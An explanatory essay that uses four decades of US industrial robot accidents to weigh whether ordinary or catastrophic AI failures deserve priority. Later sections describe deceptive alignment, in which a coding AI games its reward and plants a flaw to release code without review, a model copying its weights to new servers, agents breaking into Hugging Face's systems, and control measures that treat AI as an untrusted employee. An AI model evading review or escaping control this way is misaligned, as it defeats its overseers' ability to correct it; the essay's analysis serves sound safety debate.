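# What four decades of industrial robot accidents teach about prioritizing AI failure modes

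## Industrial robots, their accident records and two kinds of AI threat

Industrial robots are reprogrammable, powered arms or vehicles that move automatically to do factory or warehouse work. The first one in a US car plant, in 1961, pulled parts out of a die-casting machine, and carmakers began using them regularly during the 1970s. Robots have killed and injured workers since at least 1979, and death counts, injury reports, insurance claims and investigations show how. That record is relevant to a debate in AI safety about whether everyday failures or potentially catastrophic ones deserve attention first.

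The first known US death came in January 1979. Robert Williams, a 25-year-old Ford employee in Michigan, went into the third level of an automated storage system to investigate a malfunction. A transfer vehicle struck him from behind and crushed him, according to the Michigan Court of Appeals in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1987). The machine, which had an arm for retrieving parts, kept running, and nobody found Williams for another 30 minutes, according to *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023), a study from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH).

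Accounts differ even on basic facts. The court dated the death to January 26, but the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th* dates it a day earlier and describes Williams fetching a part from a bin after the robot proved too slow.

His widow sued Litton Systems, which had designed and built the storage system. The family argued that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise, and a jury awarded $10 million. Litton settled for less without admitting negligence, then tried to recover the money from Ford, arguing that Ford had agreed to train its workers and keep them out of the storage area unless the lockout, which disables the machinery, was on. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected Litton's claim in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1989) because Ford had never expressly agreed to cover such losses. The appeals decided who would pay, but not whether Ford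 had kept its promises or why the vehicle moved when it did.

### Inside a robot cell

A robot cell is the space a robot can reach, with the machines, fences and sensors around it. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, describes the parts in a manual for its inspectors, *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*. The manipulator is the robot's arm, and the end-effector is the tool at the end of it, such as a gripper or a welding torch. A controller reads the sensors and sends commands to the arm. A programmer uses a hand-held control, the teach pendant, to move the arm through a task and store the positions. Conveyors, presses, clamps and sometimes other robots stand around the arm, and a signal from one machine can start the next one moving.

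In automatic mode the robot runs its stored program, and nobody should be within reach. In manual mode a trained person may stand inside the cell with the pendant. The robot then moves at no more than 250 millimeters (10 inches) a second, slow enough for the person to get out of the way, and only while that person holds a switch in its middle position. Letting go of the switch stops the arm, and so does squeezing it harder, as a frightened person may do. Manual mode has its own dangers because some safeguards that work in automatic mode may be inactive.

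Several parties share responsibility for a cell. The manufacturer builds the robot and supplies instructions for safe use. An integrator turns it into a working installation by picking the tool, laying out the fences and connecting the other machines, and must complete a written risk assessment before the cell goes into service. The employer trains the staff, keeps the cell in its approved condition and checks that nobody has changed the safety settings. Some employers do their own integration and take on both sets of duties. Maintenance workers clear jams, clean sensors, replace parts and touch up programs, often inside the fence.

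OSHA wants a separate risk assessment for every cell, even where two cells contain identical equipment, because one may stand beside a wall and the other beside a walkway. The same arm movement can push a person aside on the walkway but crush them against the wall. Such harm is an integration failure, meaning it comes from how people installed, connected, guarded, maintained or used a machine that itself works. The employer and the manufacturer can both be at fault for such a failure. The Michigan Court of Appeals noted in the Williams case that a manufacturer has a duty not to sell defective products, while an employer has a separate duty to supervise and instruct the people who work with them.

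### Fences, locks and tags

Safeguarding devices keep people away from moving machinery or stop it when they come near. A fence keeps people out. An interlocked gate stops the robot when someone opens it, and a light curtain stops it when someone breaks a beam. Pressure-sensitive mats and laser scanners work similarly. Signs, horns and rope barriers only warn people, so OSHA treats them as additions to the other devices.

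Repairers have to go inside the fence, so they need a different kind of protection. Lockout/tagout means cutting a machine's power and locking the switch before anyone works on it. The US rule, OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, requires the steps to be done in order. The worker identifies the kinds of energy the machine uses, shuts it down, and operates the breaker, valve or disconnect that physically isolates it. The worker then fixes a lock there that identifies who applied it, and releases or restrains any energy still stored in the machine, for instance in a spring or a pressurized cylinder. The job may begin only after the worker has checked that the isolation worked. A tag, which is a label telling others to leave the switch alone, is a weaker substitute, and according to the rule, tags can create a false sense of security.

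Under the rule, only devices that physically block the energy count as lockout. Pressing a stop button doesn't qualify, because push buttons and selector switches act on the control circuit. The difference is easy to miss because a robot waiting for its next signal can look exactly like one with no power.

The rule exempts minor servicing that is routine, repetitive and integral to production, as long as the employer protects workers effectively in another way. It also can't protect programmers while they teach a robot a new path, because the power has to be on, so they depend on the slow speed and the hand-held switch.

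### What each kind of record can capture

The Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries is the most complete US source on workplace deaths, with national results going back to 1992. It covers employers of every size in every state. State agencies collect death certificates, police and news reports, compensation files and other papers, averaging about four documents per death, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries*. Robot deaths are hard to identify in the census. The coding scheme had no category specifically for robots in the years Layne studied, so Layne searched the written descriptions for words such as "robot" and "driverless" and read each match. Layne found 41 deaths and believes this is probably an undercount. Comparing deaths over time is also difficult because the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised the codes for 2011 and again for 2023,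 and figures from before and after each revision are not directly comparable.

OSHA records severe injuries that workers survive in a separate file, the *Severe Injury Reports*. Since January 2015, employers have had to report every amputation, loss of an eye or in-patient hospitalization, and OSHA publishes these reports. The file covers only workplaces under federal OSHA jurisdiction, so it omits states that run their own approved programs, including Michigan, where Williams died. It also omits deaths, which OSHA's *2024 Annual Report of work-related severe injuries and illnesses* expressly excludes. A study of both deaths and severe injuries therefore has to combine two sources with different coverage.

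Workers file compensation claims to recover medical costs and lost pay, so the records can include cuts and sprains that never led to a hospital stay. But each state has its own system, and because claims are meant to establish what the worker is owed, a file may contain plenty of detail about a broken wrist and almost none about what the robot was doing. Compensation law also affects which evidence emerges in court. In Michigan it generally shields the employer from a suit by the injured worker, which helps explain why the Williams family's case was against Litton and focused on the machine's design and the maker's warnings. Ford's conduct came up mainly because Litton sought to recover its money from Ford.

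The most detailed accounts come from NIOSH fatality investigations, in which the institute and its state partners examine individual deaths and recommend ways to prevent similar ones. For their first robot case, a 1984 death at a Michigan die-casting plant, investigators interviewed managers, union representatives, co-workers and rescuers. They also recorded the victim's training, the layout of the guardrail and the number of steps in the robot's program, which is more detail than any statistical code holds. But investigators see only some of the deaths, and they examined the Michigan one because the medical examiner asked them to. Their reports are good evidence of how a robot can kill someone, but they don't reliably show how often deaths happen that way.

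The same 1984 case shows that the early record is incomplete. *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot* (1985), published by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), NIOSH's parent agency, described it as the first documented robot-related death in the United States, based on the information NIOSH had. But Williams had died five years earlier in the same state. A jury had already returned its $10 million verdict, and by July 14, 1984, a week before the die-casting accident, Ford and Litton were in court over who should bear the cost. If federal investigators could miss a death that had led to so much litigation, they may well have missed others that drew less attention, so any count from before 1992 is best read as a minimum.

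All four records also lack a measure of exposure, such as the number of robots multiplied by the years they ran. Without it, a steady number of deaths could mean that the risk per robot stayed the same, or that robots became safer as their numbers grew. None of the four would include a robot arm swinging wildly through an empty cell.

### Three meanings of "unexpected movement"

Writing on robot safety often blames an injury on unexpected movement. The phrase covers events with quite different causes.

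Erratic motion is a malfunction in which the robot moves in a way that nobody programmed or commanded. A controller fault, a software error, electrical interference or a failure in the hydraulic or pneumatic parts can cause it. OSHA gives the example of a leaking hydraulic line that lets a robot's arm drop on a worker.

A robot can also surprise someone while following its program exactly. Complex programs contain moves that rarely happen, and one program may call another that runs at a different speed. A programmer facing an overhead robot may also command it to go left and see it go right, because the robot's left is the programmer's right. OSHA describes a case in which a robot struck a worker during programming, although the robot was working as it had been set up to. One possible cause OSHA lists is that the worker did not know what motions to expect.

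Another kind of accident happens on restart, when a stationary robot receives a signal and resumes work. In another of OSHA's examples, a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The clean sensor sent its signal, and the robot resumed its path and struck the worker. Layne summarizes fatal cases with the same pattern. One worker was on top of a robot looking for tools when an injection molding machine cycled automatically. Another was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it reactivated. Such signals are part of normal operation, but they are dangerous when a person is in the way.

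These movements need different remedies. Better electronics can reduce erratic motion, but they would not have protected the worker at the reflector, whose robot responded correctly to a correct signal. Lockout protects against all of these movements, because a robot without power or stored energy cannot move. A report that a machine "was not locked out" therefore identifies a missing protection but doesn't establish whether the machine malfunctioned. That is also unclear in the Williams case. The Michigan Supreme Court called the machine that hit him "malfunctioning", but the lower court said the malfunction was in the storage system he had gone to inspect, so the vehicle may have been making an ordinary programmed trip.

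### Ordinary and catastrophic AI failures

An ordinary AI failure is of a familiar kind, such as an error, a wrong setting, a poor deployment or a missing check, and each event does limited harm. Suppose a retailer gives a chatbot more access to its payment system than the chatbot needs, and it issues several hundred mistaken refunds before an accountant notices. The retailer loses money, corrects the permissions and carries on.

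A catastrophic failure could kill very many people or cause an irreversible loss of human control. For example, an AI system could copy itself onto computers its developers cannot reach, resist every attempt to shut it down and gain control of infrastructure that people need to live. This example is hypothetical because no AI system has caused an irreversible loss of human control so far.

Much of the concern about catastrophe centers on misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Misalignment is distinct from catastrophe, however, because a misaligned system may do only minor damage, while a badly chosen setting could do enormous damage in a system that controlled something dangerous enough. Erratic motion in a robot is also not an early form of misalignment, since an arm that jerks because of electrical noise is not pursuing a goal.

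There are three views on what the robot record implies for AI safety priorities. One is that ordinary failures should come first, because robots have hurt people mainly through bad guarding, maintenance and use, and AI will probably do most of its harm in similarly mundane ways. Another is that catastrophic failures should come first, because one such event could outweigh all the ordinary harm combined and leave nobody able to learn from it, whereas factories could improve after each death. The third is that neither kind should come first, because the same weaknesses in how organizations design, connect and supervise a system cause both small and large accidents, so the work should go into fixing those weaknesses.

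## The case for putting ordinary failures first

People who would put ordinary failures first treat the history of industrial robots as a fair guide to AI. At its strongest, their argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Robots have hurt people mainly through integration failures, such as poor installation, bad maintenance and missing guards.
2. Similar organizations, under similar pressure to save time and money, are now deploying AI.
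3. People can measure failures of this kind and already know how to fix many of them.
4. The same fixes would also limit the damage from stranger AI failures.
5. Catastrophic AI failures are either implausible or too uncertain to guide decisions now.

Conclusion: effort should go to ordinary failures first.

The argument depends heavily on the fifth premise. Someone could accept the other four and still put catastrophe first, because one enormous loss might outweigh many small ones. The fifth premise is also purely a claim about AI, so factory records can't establish it. The first premise is about robots and can be tested directly against accident records. The second and fourth depend on facts about AI and the organizations that use it. The third needs evidence about both robots and AI, since factory records can show whether fixing known hazards reduced injuries, but not whether fixes to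 AI systems work.

### Robot deaths as a precedent

In *Robots Are Already Killing People* (The Atlantic, 2023), the security writers Bruce Schneier and Davi Ottenheimer use deaths caused by robots to argue about AI policy. The essay opens with the death of Robert Williams and cites the 41 US deaths that Layne counted. Schneier and Ottenheimer see little reason to worry about a hypothetical superintelligence while machines already in use are killing people.

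Schneier and Ottenheimer take industrial regulation as their model. The Grover Shoe Factory disaster of 1905 led to rules for steam boilers, the Triangle Shirtwaist fire of 1911 led to rules on sprinklers and exits, and investigators now examine every airline crash closely. The two want lawmakers to act before the disaster this time, by requiring companies to model threats and by settling who is liable when a robot harms someone.

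The essay supports the third premise better than the first. It describes industrial robots that "malfunctioned" and killed the people trying to help, which is more a story about broken machines than about missing guards. It also repeats a claim from Gabriel Hallevy's book *When Robots Kill* (2013) about Kenji Urada, who died at Kawasaki Heavy Industries in 1981. According to Hallevy, the robot determined that pushing Urada into another machine was the most efficient way to remove a threat. A robot running a stored program makes no such judgment, and if this one had, the death would be a poor example of an ordinary failure.

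Schneier and Ottenheimer say that today's AI-related robot deaths "are no different from the robot accidents of the past", but they worry that AI-controlled robots are starting to "decide" to kill. Their main modern example is Tesla's Autopilot, which official estimates link to more than 40 deaths. Without a measure of exposure, such as miles driven, that figure can't show whether Autopilot is more dangerous than a human driver.

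An earlier paper on software that has no body, *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), argues that debates about AI risk usually take for granted that the product works. Michigan's MIDAS system is one that didn't, falsely flagging more than 20,000 unemployment claims as fraud. One of the accused, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him.

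Raji and colleagues studied how such products fail, starting with a database of more than 800 incidents and controversies. They kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology caused the reported harm. Some systems were built for impossible tasks, such as inferring criminality from a face. Others had engineering faults, broke down in conditions their designers hadn't anticipated, or never had the abilities their sellers advertised.

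This method can't show what share of AI harm comes from broken products, because it leaves out harm from products that worked. Raji and colleagues also set aside failures in the surrounding infrastructure or environment, and in a robot cell many of those would count as integration failures. Their cases show that AI often fails in ordinary ways, but they are weaker evidence that it fails in the same ways robots do.

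The paper is also dated. It called fears of losing control of a highly intelligent system "extremely premature", on the grounds that AI has to work at all before it can work too well. That was fair for the products in the sample. But by May 2026, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues accepted in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no human help, even though they criticized Google's evidence that its agents had built the operating system.

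### How fast AI spreads

The fullest statement of the view is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They count electricity as a normal technology too, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and diffusion, in which people and organizations slowly change how they work to use AI. They think benefits and harms arise mainly at the later stages. If those stages take decades, society has time to notice failures and correct them.

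Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is electricity. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they had redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers, and the productivity gains took about 40 years to show. For AI, Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 study in which 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) adds that almost a year after ChatGPT gained its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. These figures predate the long-running agents of 2026, so they are better evidence about how adoption began than about its current speed.

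Old methods can do harm even when new ones spread slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behavior, in fields such as criminal justice and insurance, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. But the applications themselves had spread widely. Caution about new methods also didn't protect hospitals from a tool that the health software company Epic made to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had looked accurate in testing partly because its data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

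Raji and colleagues give less comforting evidence about speed. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments and companies relaxed controls on data sharing to get new AI tools built, and for some time nobody tested whether they were useful. Schneier and Ottenheimer want regulation because self-driving cars and police robots are already on the streets, so their argument doesn't rely on slow adoption.

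Misuse is another exception. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) is Kapoor and Narayanan's reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their account of the economy but not of the risks. They concede that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organizations to adopt AI. Their case on misuse therefore depends on whether defenders gain more than attackers from the same tools.

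### What deployers can do

A robot's manufacturer can't foresee the layout of every work cell, and Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about AI models. A model asked to write a persuasive email usually has no information about whether the user intends it for marketing or phishing. Email filters, browser protections and staff training can still stop a phishing attack after the email is sent, whether a person or a model wrote it.

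Narayanan and Kapoor give the main responsibility for accidents to developers and to deployers, the organizations that use AI. Deployers can limit a system's access to what its task requires, monitor it, make its actions reversible and install cut-offs that stop it when it crosses a safety threshold. They are skeptical of having a person approve every action, because that person tends to start approving actions without checking them.

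They expect market forces to make many deployers careful, and regulation to fill the gaps. They cite self-driving cars, where Waymo was cautious and leads the market, while Cruise lost its license and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They believe safety caused much of the difference, though a handful of companies is weak evidence. They acknowledge that social media went differently, because it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm. Robots are closer to cars, since the machine and the injured person are in the same place, whereas a false fraud accusation like Russell's can take years to sort out.

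People in this camp agree that ordinary failures matter most, but they disagree sharply about regulation and who should have to prevent those failures. Schneier and Ottenheimer criticize OpenAI for lobbying against a European rule that would have classed models like ChatGPT as "high risk". OpenAI argued that it didn't intend its products for high-risk uses, which Schneier and Ottenheimer compare to exempting the Titanic from lifeboat inspections because the ship could also sail in warm waters. Narayanan and Kapoor think that labeling whole domains as high risk can be a mistake, and that model developers can't manage the dangers of every setting in which others use their models.

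### Resilience as a policy

Narayanan and Kapoor want resilience to be the main defense against both catastrophic and ordinary risks. They borrow a definition of resilience as a system's capacity to deal with harm, and they include advance preparations such as early warning systems, compulsory incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The fourth premise is based on the reasoning that such measures would help with many kinds of failure.

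Kapoor and Narayanan's favorite precedent is cybersecurity. Self-spreading programs called worms once did billions of dollars of damage, and the lasting response was to pay people for reporting flaws, improve software and patch it faster, not to restrict access to computers. For biological weapons, they propose better screening of orders for synthetic biology and tighter tracking of dangerous materials, which would help whether or not an attacker had used AI.

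They oppose the alternative, nonproliferation, which would limit who can obtain powerful AI. They think it would need ever more intrusive enforcement, and that a leak or a cheaper way to train models could defeat it. Some of their own proposals are also risky. They say that releasing models openly would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing such measures cautiously and being ready to change course.

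*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) also acknowledges that governments have done little to build resilience, which it calls the most neglected part of the defense against AI risks. Neglect doesn't make the policy unsound, but resilience can't justify relaxing other precautions until governments have built it.

### Implausible or too uncertain

The fifth premise has a strong version and a weak one. The strong version is that the catastrophic scenarios are implausible. Narayanan and Kapoor take this position, calling the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent. They focus on the power to change one's surroundings, which they say humans have always gained from tools, and they expect people working with AI to keep pace with AI alone in most tasks. In their guide, they say that controlling AI without first solving misalignment "doesn't even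 seem particularly hard".

The weak version of the argument is only that nobody knows enough about catastrophic risk to set priorities by it. An insurer can price car insurance using thousands of past accidents, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI catastrophe has neither a useful set of past cases nor a precise model, so estimates are personal judgments that often differ by orders of magnitude. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help settle whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty.

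Schneier and Ottenheimer call superintelligence theoretical, and Raji and colleagues called the fear of it premature. Both views are closer to the weak version, because neither claim means that a catastrophe can't happen.

The asteroid is a poor example for putting ordinary failures first, because it shows how valuable it can be to investigate an uncertain threat early, while there is still time to act. Narayanan and Kapoor want more research to reduce uncertainty, so their argument is best read as a case against costly restrictions. It gives little reason to delay studying catastrophic failures.

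If the weak version is right that we can't estimate the likelihood of an AI catastrophe from any set of past events, then we can't estimate it from four decades of robot accidents either. The ordinary causes of those accidents would be a reason to fix ordinary failures in AI, but not evidence that catastrophe is unlikely.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since said what would prove them wrong. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) is their joint statement with the AI 2027 team, whose scenario has AI transforming the world within years. In it, Narayanan and Kapoor agree that their view will have failed if, within a decade, developers build and deploy AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan defends the framework "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for instance because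 AI begins to improve itself. He and Kapoor still doubt that self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because they think the main obstacles lie outside the technology. But a forecast with these conditions is much weaker than a claim of incoherence.

### Systems that can plan

One objection to the robot analogy is that robots don't plan. Lockout works because a robot without power won't look for another way to move. An AI system that can plan might find a gap in its safeguards, or behave well until people trusted it enough to remove them.

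Narayanan and Kapoor begin their reply with the example of a robot sent to fetch paperclips from a store as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They argue that organizations let a system make important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones, so a system that misreads instructions would fail long before it could do great harm.

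This works for a clumsy system but not for one that can recognize a test and behave accordingly. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, and they regard it as an engineering problem. They point out that investigators can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to help detect it. They also want defenses outside the model, so that a deceptive system would still lack the access it needs to cause a catastrophe.

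In the joint statement, they accept that AI systems will remain misaligned on the current path, often in ways that tests don't detect. They advise treating every system as possibly misaligned and never giving it enough power to cause a catastrophe. This resembles lockout, which protects a repairer who doesn't know whether the robot is faulty. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, their critics at the AI Futures Project argue that control without alignment isn't enough.

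The advice also requires deployers to withhold power from systems that appear to work well. This is hard to reconcile with the first two premises, according to which AI is run by organizations much like those that left robots badly guarded and maintained. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business, and that regulation can strengthen the incentive to control it. But a system that performed well while concealing its aims would give its owners no such commercial warning.

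## The case for putting catastrophic failures first

People who would put catastrophic failures first worry most about a system that performs well while hiding its aims. They can accept that robots have hurt people mainly through bad guarding and maintenance, because they think those accidents involved a different kind of machine.

People who would put catastrophic failures first make four separate arguments. An AI catastrophe could do more harm than all ordinary failures combined. Recovery might be impossible. Companies and regulators have less reason to prevent a catastrophe than to fix everyday failures. And advanced AI can do things a robot arm can't, such as make plans. Each argument depends on a different premise, so one can be wrong without undermining the others.

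Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside wrote an early summary for a wide audience, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). They sorted the dangers into malicious use, competitive races, accidents inside organizations and "rogue" AI that people can't control. They acknowledged that AI systems weren't yet advanced enough to contribute to every risk on their list, but advised asking "what could go wrong?" before a catastrophe happened.

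### How Google DeepMind divides the risks

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), Google DeepMind explains why it gives everyday errors less attention in its plans for AI that can match the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper deals only with severe harm, meaning incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". It leaves the exact threshold to society but excludes harms that happen regularly, such as fatal self-driving car crashes. None of the 41 robot deaths that Layne counted would qualify.

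Shah and colleagues divide the risks into four areas. In misuse, a user deliberately gets an AI system to cause harm, for instance by attacking critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the system knowingly does something its developer didn't intend, such as giving a convincing answer that it knows is wrong. In a mistake, the system causes harm without knowing that it would. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might overload a line because it had no information that the line needed maintenance. Structural risks arise when many people, organizations and AI systems interact and no single one is at fault.

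In the technical sense used here, a system "knows" the reason for a harm if that reason lies in the system itself or in its training. If an AI system jokes about death to a user without having been told that the user is at a funeral, the joke is a mistake rather than misalignment. This definition makes misalignment broad enough that Shah and colleagues include software that turns down loan applicants because they belong to a minority group, which is an ordinary failure by most standards.

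Under these definitions, the accident at the light-beam reflector would be a mistake, since the robot had no information about the worker in its path. A factory that skipped lockout for years to keep production going would be closer to a structural risk. Shah and colleagues leave mistakes and structural risks out of their plans, so nearly everything in the robot record falls outside the problems they chose to work on.

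*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* sets structural risks aside because each needs its own remedy, often including new laws or institutions that a developer can't create alone. It also sets mistakes aside because, in its view, they are much less likely than misuse or misalignment to cause severe harm. A mistake involves no adversary, so testing and other standard safety engineering can work well against it, as in industrial safety. Defenses against an adversary should also stop many mistakes. The paper makes exceptions for military uses, where competition may push people to accept extreme risks, and for AI systems that invent a dangerous technology without recognizing the danger.

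This reasoning holds only if organizations use the precautions. Lockout is simple, yet workers have died next to machines that still had power. The DeepMind ranking also covers only severe harm, and Shah and colleagues say that other risks matter too. Putting catastrophe first overall therefore requires a reason to rank severe harm above ordinary harm.

### The size of the loss

One reason to put catastrophic failures first is the number of people they could kill. Suppose ordinary AI failures killed 1,000 people a year, and a safety program could prevent half of those deaths. If a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people on Earth, a program that lowered the yearly probability of that catastrophe by more than about 1 in 16 million (500 divided by eight billion) would save more lives on average. The figures are invented, but they show why someone can put catastrophe first while thinking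 it very unlikely.

The case depends on the work lowering the probability by at least that much, and nobody can measure so small a change. Someone who expects a reduction of 1 in a million will reach the opposite conclusion from someone who expects 1 in a billion, and no accident statistics can show which of them is right.

The argument is much stronger if the probability is not tiny, but experts disagree widely about that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that some experts find human extinction through loss of control plausible, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time. More than 100 experts with differing views contributed to the report, including Kapoor as one of the writers and Narayanan as a senior adviser.

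People could also use AI to cause a huge loss, even if it has no aims of its own and never escapes human control. Hendrycks and colleagues cited an estimate that 30,000 people had the skills and equipment to create new pathogens, and they feared that AI assistants could multiply that number many times.

### Learning from the first failure

For most risks, Shah and colleagues recommend "observe and mitigate", in which a company releases a technology in stages, watches for harm and then adds safety measures aimed at the harm it finds. They warn that rules made too early can backfire. NIOSH's investigation of the 1984 die-casting death worked in a similar way.

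Learning from accidents doesn't work if the first accident is one that society can't survive or undo. Scientists on the Manhattan Project worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere, and they had to rule it out by calculation because a trial could have killed everyone. Shah and colleagues want similar caution about severe harm from AI, though they admit that precautions based on thin evidence are more likely to be the wrong ones.

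Robert Williams's death was irreversible too, but Ford, Litton and the courts could still learn from it. The argument from irreversibility therefore holds only if a catastrophe would also destroy or disempower whoever might learn from it. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control more loosely, as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control "either extremely costly or impossible".

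*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a paper on how to respond to loss of control, centers on whether recovery is extremely costly or impossible. Survivors could still investigate and change the rules after an extremely costly loss of control, but not if recovery were impossible, though even then people might survive without being in charge of the world.

The argument also depends on the assumption that people won't learn the same lesson from a smaller failure first. Shah and colleagues are fairly hopeful that they will, because they don't expect large, sudden jumps in AI capabilities. They think developers can therefore test safety methods on weaker systems and discover wrong assumptions early. That would give society several chances to learn, but only if stronger systems fail in the same ways as weaker ones.

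### Who already has a reason to act

Frequent failures create incentives to fix them. Insurers can price the losses, regulators can count them, and victims can sue, as the Williams family did. A company has less incentive to prevent a catastrophe, because it can't lose more than everything it owns, however many people it harms.

Shah and colleagues make a narrow version of this argument when they point out that many people are already working to make AI more capable, which also reduces mistakes. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, made a broader version in September 2026. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he said that AI companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks, yet say they are locked in a race to make them more powerful.

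The case for putting catastrophic failures first assumes that extra effort would achieve more against them than against ordinary failures. That can change as catastrophic failures get more attention. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of their most advanced models. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that California has passed a law that includes loss of control among the incidents developers should report.

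People also don't always fix a failure when they have a reason to. Michigan, for example, was slow to clear Brian Russell. Some everyday failures are neglected because the people they hurt have little power, so neglect doesn't reliably distinguish catastrophic failures from everyday ones.

### Machines that can plan around their guards

Unlike a robot arm behind a fence, advanced AI may be able to understand what confines it, look for gaps and copy itself elsewhere. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend treating an AI model like an untrusted employee, with limited access and constant monitoring.

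They illustrate the danger with an AI system that writes software. During training, the system is rewarded whenever its developers use its code. It learns to get code accepted, which is slightly different from writing good code, and it takes shortcuts where reviewers are unlikely to notice. The developers come to trust it and give it more permissions. It then slips in a flaw that lets it release code without review. A long run of good performance gives a robot in a cell no such opportunity.

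Shah and colleagues call this deceptive alignment and think it requires three conditions. They consider the first, an ability to plan, very likely to emerge as AI improves, and the second, flawed rewards, already very common. They are least sure of the third, which is that training would produce a harmful goal that a system pursues over a long period. They rate this anywhere from very unlikely to plausible, and as of 2025 they had not seen it. The argument from difference in kind also depends on the third condition, because a system that can plan around its guards is dangerous only if it has some tendency to do so.

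Bengio and colleagues add that a dangerous system would also need an opportunity, such as access to cloud computers or permission to run code. They found early signs of the relevant abilities in laboratory studies. In one, a model copied to new servers what researchers had told it were its own code and weights (the numbers that training produces). But models couldn't reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power, and Bengio and colleagues concluded that AI couldn't yet operate on its own for long enough to escape control.

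Their evidence stops in late 2025, and the long-running agents of 2026 have already weakened that last conclusion.

The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, reviewed the risk of losing control of AI in September 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel called it an open question whether today's safeguards will work once agents can understand them and plan around them. The panel didn't predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI would remain controllable.

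### What a clean robot record can show

People who put catastrophe first think the robot record would look the same whether or not advanced AI was dangerous. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, makes the point precisely. Let C be the claim that advanced AI is likely to cause a catastrophe, and let R be the fact that no industrial robot has caused one. Learning R multiplies the odds of C by this ratio:

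P(R if C is true) / P(R if C is false)

A robot arm bolted to a factory floor couldn't cause a global catastrophe in either case. Both probabilities are therefore close to 1, as is their ratio, so the odds hardly change. For the same reason, no one can cite robot deaths as evidence that AI catastrophe is likely. Years of safe use would be stronger evidence if the machines could cause a catastrophe, although how much stronger is a difficult statistical question.

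A clean record can also hide narrow escapes. A count of nuclear wars, for example, leaves out the near miss that Hendrycks and colleagues describe from October 1962, when US warships were trying to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. The submarine's captain and political officer had both agreed to fire a nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, who commanded the whole flotilla, happened to be on board and talked the captain out of it.

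### Whether anything could count against the argument

If a clean record can't weaken the case for catastrophe, it is fair to ask what could. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the AI company Mechanize, raise this objection to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say that a book with that title should be full of evidence, and that this one isn't. They don't oppose safety research, but they expect developers to make AI safe through repeated improvement, as they believe has happened so far.

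The objection is a serious one because someone convinced of the risk could dismiss every quiet year as uninformative and treat every incident as a warning, so that nothing ever lowered their estimate of it. People can also disagree about what an incident shows. Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, sees the Hugging Face breach as a combination of a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) see the same incident as a failure of corporate oversight, and they think the panel sidelined corporate liability, a tried and tested remedy.

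Some defenders reply that a lack of proof doesn't make a probability zero, a point that Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* illustrates with early worries about the new coronavirus. That is true, but it applies equally to every imaginable disaster, so it doesn't help in deciding which ones deserve money.

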